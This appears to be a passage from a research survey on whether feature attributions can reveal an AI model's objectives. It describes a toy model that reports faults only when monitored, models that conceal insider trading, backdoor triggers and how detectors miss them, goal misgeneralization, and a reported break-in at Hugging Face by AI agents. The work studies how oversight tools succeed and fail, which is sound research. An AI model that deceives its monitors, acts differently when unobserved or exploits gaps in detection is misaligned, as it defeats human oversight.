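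Others look for an internal representation of the outcome that guides choice. Evidence for one has to come from inside the model and should include interventions, since a representation might be present without guiding anything. Arghal and colleagues studied a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through grid mazes towards a goal square. From its activations they decoded rough maps that labelled about 70% of the squares correctly. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% on average were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. Altering the activations in a single layer did not change the model's moves. They changed only when all layers were altered at once, so the causal role of these maps remains uncertain.

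Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a goal has any fixed internal signature. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' weights could not tell the tasks apart better than chance. Raw weights are an unpromising input for such a test, so this is weak evidence about better tools. Still, very different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They add that a mouse might reliably find cheese while representing only "something yellow", in which case part of its goal lies in its surroundings.

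### A planner and a table with the same attributions

Attributions divide one score at one input, which is a long way from any of this evidence. For methods with implementation invariance, the gap is a matter of logic:

1. Shapley values and integrated gradients depend only on the function a model computes, together with the baseline or data distribution the overseer supplies.
2. A system that plans and a system that looks up its answers in a table can compute the same function.
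3. The two systems then receive identical attributions at every input.
4. These attributions therefore cannot tell goal-directed computation from an imitation of it.

Step 1 follows from the formulas, which contain only the function's outputs (for Shapley values) or its gradients (for integrated gradients).

The icy floor gives an example of step 2. Let p be the probability that the mouse moves the way it chose, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. A planner takes both numbers as inputs, works out the chance of cheese after each move and subtracts:

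S = [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)].

At p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, S is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the planner goes right. The formula simplifies to (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which a table with four entries can reproduce. The entry is 1 if p and q are both 0 or both 1, and −1 if one is 0 and the other is 1. For values in between, the table system takes a weighted average of the four entries, with more weight on those closer to p and q. This average equals S exactly, but no step in the calculation represents a move, a consequence or cheese. Against a baseline of p = q = 1/2, where the score is 0, Shapley values and integrated gradients both assign 0.2 to each input, for the planner and the table alike.

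On the internal account of objectives, the planner may have an objective and the table cannot, so attributions that are identical for both miss the difference the overseer wants to detect. On a purely behavioural account, there is no such difference, because the two systems behave alike. The objective then belongs to the function as a whole, and the overseer could investigate that function by running it. Running it is also enough to compute the attributions, since Shapley values are sums of outputs and comparing outputs at nearby inputs approximates a gradient to any desired accuracy.

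Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a study of inferring rewards, that if two candidates produce the same data, they also agree on anything computed from those data. The proof takes one line and applies to any subject. Here the candidates are mechanisms and the data are the function's values. Attributions are computed from those values, so two mechanisms that compute the same function have the same attributions.

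The reporting model has the same ambiguity. A system with the table R = F × M might aim to win its monitor's approval, reporting faults when someone is there to see and hiding them otherwise. It might equally be a safety design that prevents false alarms by sending a fault report only if the sensor detects a fault and a supervisor is at the desk to confirm it. If both systems multiply F by M, all their attributions are the same. An overseer who took M's share of 1/2 as a sign of deceit would therefore reject a sensible safety feature.

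Changing the effects of reporting would distinguish the two systems. If supervisors began to penalise fault reports, a system organised around approval would stop sending them, perhaps only after further training, while the two-key system would carry on as before. None of the four rows in the table covers this experiment.

### What attributions can still contribute

Input attributions summarise the function a model computes, so they can't distinguish between mechanisms that compute the same function. They do take much less computation than estimating the gradient from outputs alone. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the model represents each by 4,000 numbers, that estimate would take about four million extra queries, while a single backward pass through the network gives the same information. This is a good reason to use attributions to decide where to look.

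A stronger reply is that no real language model could be a lookup table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, far more than any network could list, so a network that responds sensibly to new prompts must contain something more compact than a table. That inference is fair, but it rests on the model's size and the breadth of its behaviour, not on the attributions. An imitation can also be compact, as with the expression (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is shorter than the planner's own calculation.

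An overseer also learns more from attributions at many inputs than from those at one. If signs of monitoring received large shares of the attribution in hundreds of unrelated tasks, the overseer would have found a pattern worth explaining, and on a behavioural account, objectives consist of such patterns. But even attributions at every input could reveal at most the whole function the model computes, and research on inferring preferences shows how much about its objectives would still be undetermined.

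DeepLIFT lacks invariance, so it might give the planner and the table different shares, but it also gave different shares to networks A and B, neither of which plans. To treat a difference as a sign of planning, the overseer would need to know what planning looks like in the wiring, and Rajcic and Søgaard's point suggests that it has no single form. Methods that examine internal features one by one have a better chance of detecting planning, but only experiments can show whether they do.

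### Inferring preferences from complete behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores what happens, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that a large set of reward functions fits the observed behaviour, even assuming that behaviour is optimal. For example, every policy is optimal if the reward is always zero. Ng and Russell proposed choosing among these reward functions with heuristics, such as preferring the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

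Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly how much a reward can vary without changing the policy, assuming unlimited data, a known environment and a correct account of how the policy arises from the reward. One such variation is potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. Over a whole route, every Φ after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the discounted additions sum to −Φ(start) whatever route the agent takes. (Shapley contributions cancel in the same way along an order of arrival.) If Φ is 5 in monitored states and 0 elsewhere, the added terms depend on monitoring, but the agent has no reason to act differently.

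This freedom doesn't affect predictions of what the agent will do in the same environment, because all the candidate rewards favor the same actions there, but it matters when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever actions have a different distribution of outcomes than before, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can assign those actions any expected value. Their proof assumes that rewards may depend on the state an action leads to. An overseer who tests a model under monitoring and then releases it is making this kind of change.

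Varied evidence can help a good deal in identifying an agent's objective. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch consider agents whose policies include a measured amount of randomness. They show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, resolve the ambiguity. Arghal and colleagues describe earlier work by Amin and Singh, who found that an observer who can design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, provided the agent sees everything relevant, maximises its utility and generalises perfectly to new settings. Arghal and colleagues think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

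In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Their observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, and they describe the agent by a reward R and a planner p that turns rewards into policies. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. For example, a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. The reporting model's table is therefore consistent with a model that pursues approval competently, one that pursues openness incompetently, and one that pursues disapproval but always chooses the worst action for getting it.

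Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour is not enough to identify its objective. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Some of the shortest explanations are also absurd, such as one in which the agent wants nothing and just happens to act this way. They assume that length is measured in a reasonable programming language. They also conjecture that sensible explanations of human behaviour are longer than absurd ones, and support this with evidence of how intricate human biases are.

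They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as rational, which behaviour alone can't supply. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that the inference requires a model of how behaviour relates to preferences. An AI overseer has access to the training process and the weights, and so may have better grounds for such a model than someone studying humans, but the attributions would not provide those grounds.

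According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), even an optimal agent's past behaviour narrows its future actions in new environments only to a range, because the observer doesn't know how the agent pictures the world. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the result closest to the reporting model. If models can respond to signs of evaluation, and two of them agree on every tested input but differ elsewhere, no test on those inputs can separate them. The theorem assumes that such pairs exist, so it adds little to its premises, but R = F and R = F × M are one such pair when every test is monitored. An attribution with an unmonitored baseline would separate these two, but so would querying the model directly on an unmonitored input.

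### One score, many steps

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its next input. Pursuing an objective may take hundreds of these steps, while an attribution explains a single score by dividing it into shares among features. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that these shares have no fixed meaning until someone specifies the question. An attribution contract does this by naming the score, what stays fixed, the output to explain, the process that generates that output, and the features that may receive shares.

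In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the score for "noir" is divided among all earlier tokens, most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If the model's own words are held fixed and the score is divided among only the prompt tokens, it goes mainly to "black". Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating the first attribution as a measure of the prompt's influence.

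The effect is large in practice. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to the answers the model OLMoE gave to 120 factual questions. The model's earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution (ignoring signs) and the question 25%. Holding the model's tokens fixed replaced nearly half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens. The rankings also depended on the score being explained. Those for a token's probability and its log probability had a correlation of only 0.47, although the two scores always rise and fall together.

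A two-step version of the reporting model shows how a trigger can slip between contracts. The model first writes a note, N = M, recording whether someone is monitoring, and then computes R = F × N. An honest model that keeps the same log writes N = M and computes R = F. For a monitored fault and a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are:

| What the attribution explains | Dishonest model | Honest model |
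|---|---|---|
| The report, with F, M and the note eligible | F 1/2, M 0, note 1/2 | F 1, M 0, note 0 |
| The report, with the note fixed | F 1, M 0 | F 1, M 0 |
| The note and the report together, with the text fixed | F 1, M 1 | F 1, M 1 |

Every sum is exact. M receives nothing for the dishonest report because its influence passed through the note. When the note is eligible, it receives a share of 1/2, which gives the overseer a lead, but connecting the note to M takes a separate attribution. Holding the note fixed makes the two models look the same. Adding the scores for both pieces of text, as Nguyen's contract for whole passages does with log-probabilities, gives M a nonzero score again, but it does so for the honest model too. Switching monitoring off and letting each model write afresh distinguishes them, since only the honest one still reports the fault.

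Nguyen also found that integrated gradients can fail premise 1 on some language models. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its blocks. As the input moves along the line from the baseline, the choice of blocks changes abruptly and the output jumps. Integrated gradients add up slopes, so they miss the jumps. The median gap between the sum of the attributions and the correct total was 56% of that total with 20 steps along the line, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Fixing the choice of blocks reduced the gap to 17% with 200 steps.

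The rankings were still useful. For 91% of targets, deleting top-ranked tokens lowered the score more than deleting tokens in random order, and the size of the completeness gap had little to do with how well the rankings worked. Nguyen points out that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not formally apply here because the method is no longer complete. However, losing completeness gives an overseer no new guarantee.

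### From a misleading output to a deceptive mechanism

Researchers face a similar gap when they infer deceptive computation from what a model writes. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It trades without admitting it a quarter of the time, although nothing in the mechanism exists to mislead anyone. Shkolnikov names four such mistakes and tests each on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

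| Misattribution | Mistaken inference | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | A later report of a choice shows that the model had already made it | After an instruction to choose secretly among ten options, later answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt had stated the secret choice, it received about 99.9% of the probability |
| Selection | A false answer shows that the model preferred it | Random sampling produced false answers even where the model scored the true one higher |
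| Utility | A preference for a false answer shows that the benefit of misleading someone caused it | Preference for concealment was 33 points (Gemma) and 13 points (Qwen) higher when the recipient didn't already know the truth |
| Emergence | Deception in a new setting shows that the model developed the strategy itself | Supplying the deceptive tactic raised concealment by 48 and 24 points over supplying only a motive for it |

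Attribution avoids the selection mistake because it explains the model's score for an answer before any sampling. It helps less with the utility question. In that experiment, a simulated trader had used a secret tip, and the prompts differed in whether the manager already knew about it. An overseer could use one prompt as the input and the other as the baseline, treating the sentence about the manager as a single feature. Completeness and the dummy condition would then assign the whole difference in score to that sentence, but the overseer could have found that difference by subtracting one score from the other. The result also varied a great deal with the wording of the question. Gemma's 33-point effect is the average of 59 points under positive wording and 8 under negative wording.

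In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, which bears on premise 4, some prompts told the trader, "Your objective is to maximise quarterly returns." This sentence strengthened Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the trader's gains, but also by 3 points when concealment forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. An attribution might correctly give the sentence a large share, but an overseer who concluded that the model was pursuing returns would still be wrong, or at least unsupported. Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory because the models did not reliably register the payoffs.

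Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment so far shows a deceptive objective originating in a model, since the prompt or the training data could always have supplied it. This matters less for a certificate than it might seem, because an objective learned in training can shape a model's behaviour as strongly as one that arose another way.

Input attributions do not determine where an objective resides. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Math for AI safety* traces the goal behind the break-in to another AI agent, while Shkolnikov traces it to the task prompt and to the surrounding software that kept calling the models until they finished. An attribution for any one of the models' outputs could give a large share to the words that carried the goal without showing whether the goal belonged to the model, to another agent or to the system as a whole.

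## Tests of input attributions against planted cues and triggers

The objections to premise 4 so far concern what attributions could reveal in principle, but researchers have also tested what they reveal in practice. They plant something in a model's training data and check whether attributions point to it. Some plant a spurious cue, which predicts the right answer in training but is unrelated to the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Others plant a trojan (also called a backdoor), which pairs a trigger with a particular wrong output. Neither is an objective, so these tests are easier than an overseer's job of identifying a model's objectives.

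People often confuse three things that an attribution might do for an overseer. In the reporting model, R = F × M, they are:

- explaining an output, when the model has stayed silent about a fault and the overseer wants to know which input was responsible
- noticing a trigger, when every test took place under monitoring and the overseer wants to know whether anything would change the model's behaviour
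- identifying a purpose, when the overseer knows that silence depends on M and wants to know whether the model seeks its monitor's approval or follows a two-key safety rule.

The experiments show that attributions can sometimes explain an output. They give little reason to think that attributions can reveal a trigger that is absent from the inputs being examined, or identify the purpose of the triggered behaviour.

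### Explaining an output when the cue is present

Most tests with known answers date from 2019 to 2023 and use image classifiers. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures that showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When shown only backgrounds, the network gave the matching label 97% of the time. For 190 pictures, they compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two ideals, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones. The strict ideal puts all the weight on the background. The lenient ideal weights the background by the method's own map of the same background without an animal.

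| Method | Complete? | Match with strict ideal | Match with lenient ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | yes | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Expected gradients (integrated gradients averaged over training images as baselines) | yes | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Kernel SHAP | yes | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Plain gradient | no | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| VarGrad (how much the gradient varies under added noise) | no | 0.075 | 0.98 |

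Integrated gradients matched the strict ideal best, but completeness doesn't separate good methods from bad ones here. The plain gradient beat Kernel SHAP on both comparisons, even though only Kernel SHAP satisfies completeness. VarGrad came second to last on one comparison and first on the other, so a method's success depends heavily on the map it is supposed to match.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, doubted that either ideal was right. They found that a model trained on these pictures could also do well from the animals alone, so it didn't have to rely only on the backgrounds. In their own experiment, they took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and altered every picture with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or shifting the colours. Nothing else predicted the label,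 so a network could do well only by using the alteration.

They trained 100 networks this way, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, almost all the attribution should have fallen in the region that the alteration affects. Of the five methods they tested, SHAP did best and was the only complete one. On average it put 69% of its attribution, ignoring signs, in a region that covered 40% of the picture. A random map would have put 40% there.

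The other 31% doesn't violate completeness, but exact Shapley values would have assigned zero to pixels that the network ignored. Either the estimates were inaccurate, or the network reacted to other pixels when SHAP masked parts of the image.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the maps often picked up the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even when the absence was the reason for a negative answer. This matters for the reporting model because its trigger is the absence of monitoring. SHAP also attributed more to conspicuous watermarks than to faint ones, although people need the most help with the faint ones. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to test an attribution method before relying on it for a real model, by training a model that must use a known feature and checking that the method highlights it.

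Trojans should be easier to find, since they tie a trigger strongly to an output. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted several in image classifiers. One trojan made a network label 95.8% of pictures containing a smiley emoji as a bullfrog. They ran 16 attribution methods on 100 pictures containing trigger patches and measured the correlation between each attribution map and the patch's true location. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using the network.

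Only occlusion, which covers part of the picture and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. It measures dependence directly and does not aim for an exact sum. Sampled Shapley values and four methods that are not complete beat the edge detector modestly on average. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP were also tested but were not among the methods that beat it. The measure is harsh, because a map that correctly highlighted only the smiley's eyes and mouth would match the whole patch poorly.

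Trigger words in text seem easier to locate than patches in pictures. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) uses a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the network and aims to conserve its total. In a poisoned text classifier, an inserted trigger word scores higher than the ordinary words around it, so a threshold on the scores can identify it. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that trigger words receive more attribution in language models with trojans than in clean ones.

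*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports the highest success rate. Attributing a detector's alerts to input words identified the trigger in 499 of 500 cases, but the researchers had calibrated the detector on the same kind of backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), integrated gradients singled out a trigger word, but when the trigger was the text's length, the attribution spread over a whole region of the text.

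Choosing an attribution method is also difficult. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted word shortcuts in classifiers built on BERT and on LSTMs, an older type of network. Some of the most popular methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while one that others had judged too simplistic did remarkably well on BERT.

Tests on larger language models often use no planted answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which covers models of up to 32 billion parameters, remove the tokens with the highest attributions and measure how far the output's score falls. Zhou and colleagues describe a flaw in such tests. If either of two words is enough to produce an answer, removing only one leaves the answer unchanged, and the test wrongly scores that word as useless.

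### When the user does not suspect the cue

In the tests above, the researchers knew which cue to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the user does not know the cue. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and gave one class in each dataset a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as reliant on the cue if adding the cue to pictures from other classes made the model assign more than 85% of them to the cue's class. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10%.

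Integrated gradients was the only complete method among the four they compared. Its results for the tag, again measured by structural similarity, were:

| What they compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant model's map of a tagged picture, with an ideal map of the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged picture, with the same ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
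| The two models' maps of an untagged picture, with each other | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

A user who suspects the tag can add it to a picture and see whether the map highlights it. If the model relies on the tag, the map usually does. But for the dog pictures, the normal model's maps matched the tag almost as well, so this user would often have wrongly concluded that the normal model relied on it. All four methods also did poorly with the blurred background, even when the user knew about it.

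The false alarms are consistent with the rule that a non-zero share proves dependence, because a normal model's score may respond slightly to the tag without its answer changing. *Feature salience* (2026) offers a broader explanation. It argues that attributions from methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP depend more on how much a feature stands out than on how informative it is. It applies this argument to a well-known success, in which relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark and researchers then found that the watermark indicated whether a picture showed a horse or a car. If this argument is right, relevance propagation might have highlighted the watermark even if it had been equally common in both classes.

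A user with no suspicion and no tagged pictures can make only the comparison in the table's last row. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods conclusively revealed the reliance in this situation. By their own rule of thumb, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so for integrated gradients the reliant model's maps did look different from the normal model's. That difference is hard to interpret because two normal models might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes their conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. But an overseer rarely has an otherwise identical model without the reliance to use for comparison.

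People may also fail to act on what a map shows. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model. Some saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture and is not complete. They gave models that relied on a cue a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible cues. Participants who saw no explanation gave these models a median rating of 4. The maps made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the models. In the 2020 study, which had 54 participants, the median rating with integrated gradients was 3 both for a normal model and for one that relied on backgrounds.

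### Noticing a trigger that no input contains

If a prompt doesn't contain the trigger word, input attribution can't assign that word a share, and an overseer who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately choose a baseline that contains it.

Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine methods that generate pictures likely to set off a trojan, without needing an example of the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the generated pictures and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time, and no method on its own raised their accuracy above 50%. None worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture.

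A 2023 competition set a similar problem for language models. Participants received models with planted triggers and the outputs those triggers produced, and had to reconstruct the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its author's best run scored 0.987 out of 1 for finding inputs that produced the outputs. The run scored only 0.167 for matching the real triggers, compared with 0.14 for random guesses. Many inputs can lead to the same output, so finding one doesn't reveal which one is the planted trigger.

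Other recent work looks for triggers in places where input attributions don't:

- In the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a suspect model's weights with those of clean models and ranks the vocabulary by a score computed from the differences. With its better statistic, the top-ranked word belonged to the trigger in all 15 trials, on four models with up to about 500 million parameters. A simpler statistic failed on a model with 1.5 billion, and nobody has tried the better one at that size.
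- In the training data. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction to regions of particular training images, and report finding patch shortcuts that ordinary attribution failed to expose. *UNMASK* (2026) starts from a list of candidate cues for a text classifier. It looks at examples where a cue is present but the correct label contradicts it, checks whether the classifier follows the cue anyway, and tests the survivors by changing the text.
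- During use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) flags suspicious inputs as they arrive. For a simple, well-learned trigger, its method scored above 0.94 at separating triggered from ordinary inputs, where 0.5 is guessing, and so did detectors that monitor internal activations. A contextual trigger was harder for the activation-based detectors.

Each of these needs something that an overseer may lack: clean models, the training data, or a trigger that has already turned up.

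### Identifying what the behaviour is for

Tests on game-playing agents come closer to testing objectives, because the agents act over many steps and researchers can change the game to see what the agents are pursuing. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence an agent, to judge whether agents made decisions for the right or wrong reasons. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed this practice and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

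Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims with three kinds of saliency map, none of which is complete. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the maps had highlighted the area around a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When they moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting didn't move with the gap, as it should have if the agent was aiming at gaps.

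In Amidar, a game of mazes and enemies, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the highlighting hardly changed, and its correlation with the harm was between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps correctly marked the score as important, but they didn't show how the agent used it. A third hypothesis was that enemies light up as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid them. It also failed, since an enemy's distance had almost no effect on its highlighting. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that studies still typically took a few moments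 from a single agent and judged the maps by eye.

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used a complete method and checked it more carefully. Their agent played CoinRun, a game where the only reward is a coin at the far right of each level, past various hazards. The network chose actions and estimated its chance of finishing the level. Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients to divide this estimate among the activations of a hidden layer that detects objects, with zero activations as the baseline. Coins usually received positive shares and enemies negative ones.

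To check the analysis, they edited the weights to remove the feature that responded to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, the agent's failures due to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. The attribution had therefore found a feature that the agent used. But making the buzzsaws invisible raised the figure to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them that the attribution had missed.

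Hilton and colleagues gave a reason to be cautious about inferring from the coin's positive share that the agent's goal was the coin. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2 points there, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Either way, the estimates and the agent's success in ordinary levels would be the same.

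*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the coin away from the end of the level. Agents trained on ordinary levels generally ignored it and ran on to the end. The agent that Hilton and colleagues had published did the same, although it was tested on a slightly different version of the game. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, which suggests that the first agent mostly picked up coins in passing.

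When the coin was moved, it generally stopped receiving positive attribution, which is evidence about what the agent had learned. But an overseer has to move the coin to get this evidence, and can then just watch the agent run past it.

The estimate may also be the wrong output to explain. In the 2021 experiments, it was highest when the agent was touching a wall it hadn't yet passed, but the agent kept going past walls to the right. An attribution of the estimate could therefore describe an aim the agent didn't act on.

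Changing the training levels changes what the agent pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected it wherever it was. In an ordinary level, where the coin is at the end, a positive attribution share for the coin would be consistent with an agent that pursues the coin or one that pursues the end of the level.

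## Attribution to internal features in models with planted objectives

A share for a word or a coin shows where an influence entered the model, but not what the model computed from it. Premise 4 might be easier to defend if shares were assigned to something inside the model with a clearer meaning. For example, if an internal signal were active whenever a text was about deceiving inspectors, an overseer could interpret its share much more easily than a share for the word "leak".

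Sparse autoencoders supply candidates for such signals. Researchers train these networks to express a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers, as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. These directions are called latents, or features in many papers. Researchers interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active or by looking at the words it makes more likely.

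### Latent attribution

At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, asked which latents led a model to write a particular answer. One way to find out is to reset a latent to its average level over many prompts and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. But their autoencoders typically have two million latents, and each reset needs a separate run of the model. They therefore estimate all the effects at once from the gradient:

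δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

Here a is the list of activations at one token of the prompt, ā is its average over many prompts, and d is the latent's direction. The gradient g is the rate at which the loss changes with the activations, and the loss is higher when the model assigns the answer a lower probability. The first factor, with the minus sign, is the rate at which the answer becomes more likely as the latent rises. The second is how far the latent is from its usual level. A positive δ means the latent supported the answer.

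This is a first-order estimate, so it assumes that the gradient is constant between the latent's present level and its average. The assumption fails wherever the output has levelled off, which is also why the plain gradient failed in Sundararajan and colleagues' single-feature example. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn of this problem on the flat part of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function. They mention integrated gradients as a remedy but use the simpler formula.

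The method is not complete. Suppose F and M in the reporting model are latents with an average level of 0, and the output is R = F × M. For a reported fault, the formula assigns 1 to each latent, for a total of 2, although the output is only 1 above its baseline. Both numbers still correctly describe dependence, since resetting either latent alone would cancel the report. Overlap between latents also makes the sum wrong. Two million directions cannot all be at right angles in a space with far fewer dimensions, and if two latents pointed the same way, the formula would assign the whole effect to each.

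Many of the latents that support an answer relate to its topic or grammar. To isolate a behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample several answers to the same prompt, pick one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and subtract one answer's attributions from the other's. They then average these differences over many pairs. Averaging works because the same latents recur in every prompt. It wouldn't work for attributions to words by position, since the seventh word of one prompt is unrelated to the seventh word of another.

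They tried this on two models. OpenAI had trained one to give inaccurate health information, and it had become misaligned on many other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For this model, they used 35 pairs of answers to select the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution. The words most closely associated with the top latents included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy". They used 148 pairs for the other model, which sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

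They checked the selected latents by steering, which means pushing a model's activations along or against a latent while the model writes new answers. They steered the misaligned models away from the bad behaviour and separate, well-behaved models towards it. They compared the 100 latents chosen by attribution with the 100 whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a well-behaved one. In both steering tests, more of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. Steering doesn't use the attribution formula, so these results are separate evidence that attribution finds latents that affect behaviour.

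The same latent ranked first in both cases. It also had the strongest steering effect of the latents tested, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent because it is most active on heated political writing, and steering with it produces aggressive, extreme language.

The attribution identifies a readable latent, and a separate test confirmed that this latent has a large effect. But the latent describes a manner of speaking, not an outcome that the model is trying to bring about. It also drives two quite different faults, so an overseer who saw that it had a large share of the attribution would not know which fault to expect. The method needs examples of the bad behaviour to start from, so it is better suited to explaining a known fault than to discovering a hidden one.

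### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Anthropic's attribution graphs return to exact sums. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use them to follow the steps between a prompt and the next word, from latent to latent. They build a graph as follows:

1. **Replace.** Parts of a language model called MLP blocks process the information held at each token. Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for these blocks, a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates their outputs using a small number of active latents.
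2. **Correct.** For the prompt under study, they measure how far the substitute's output falls short of the real one at each layer and add the difference back in. In the graph, these corrections are error nodes.
3. **Freeze.** They fix the attention weights and the normalisation at the values these take for this prompt, much as Golden does for the detached Jacobian.
4. **Multiply.** The edge from one latent to another is the first latent's activation times the fixed weight that connects them.

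All of the corrected model's activations and outputs match the original's exactly, and the edges into a latent sum to that latent's input.

Error nodes make the sum exact however little the latents reproduce. Suppose that a block adds 10 to the score for sending a report. If the transcoder's latents reproduce 8 of this, the error node supplies the other 2. If the transcoder had no latents at all, the error node would supply all 10, and the sum would still be exact. An error node has no readable meaning and no incoming edges, so whatever passes through it cannot be traced further back. The graph therefore accounts for the whole output, but part of that account may be unexplained error.

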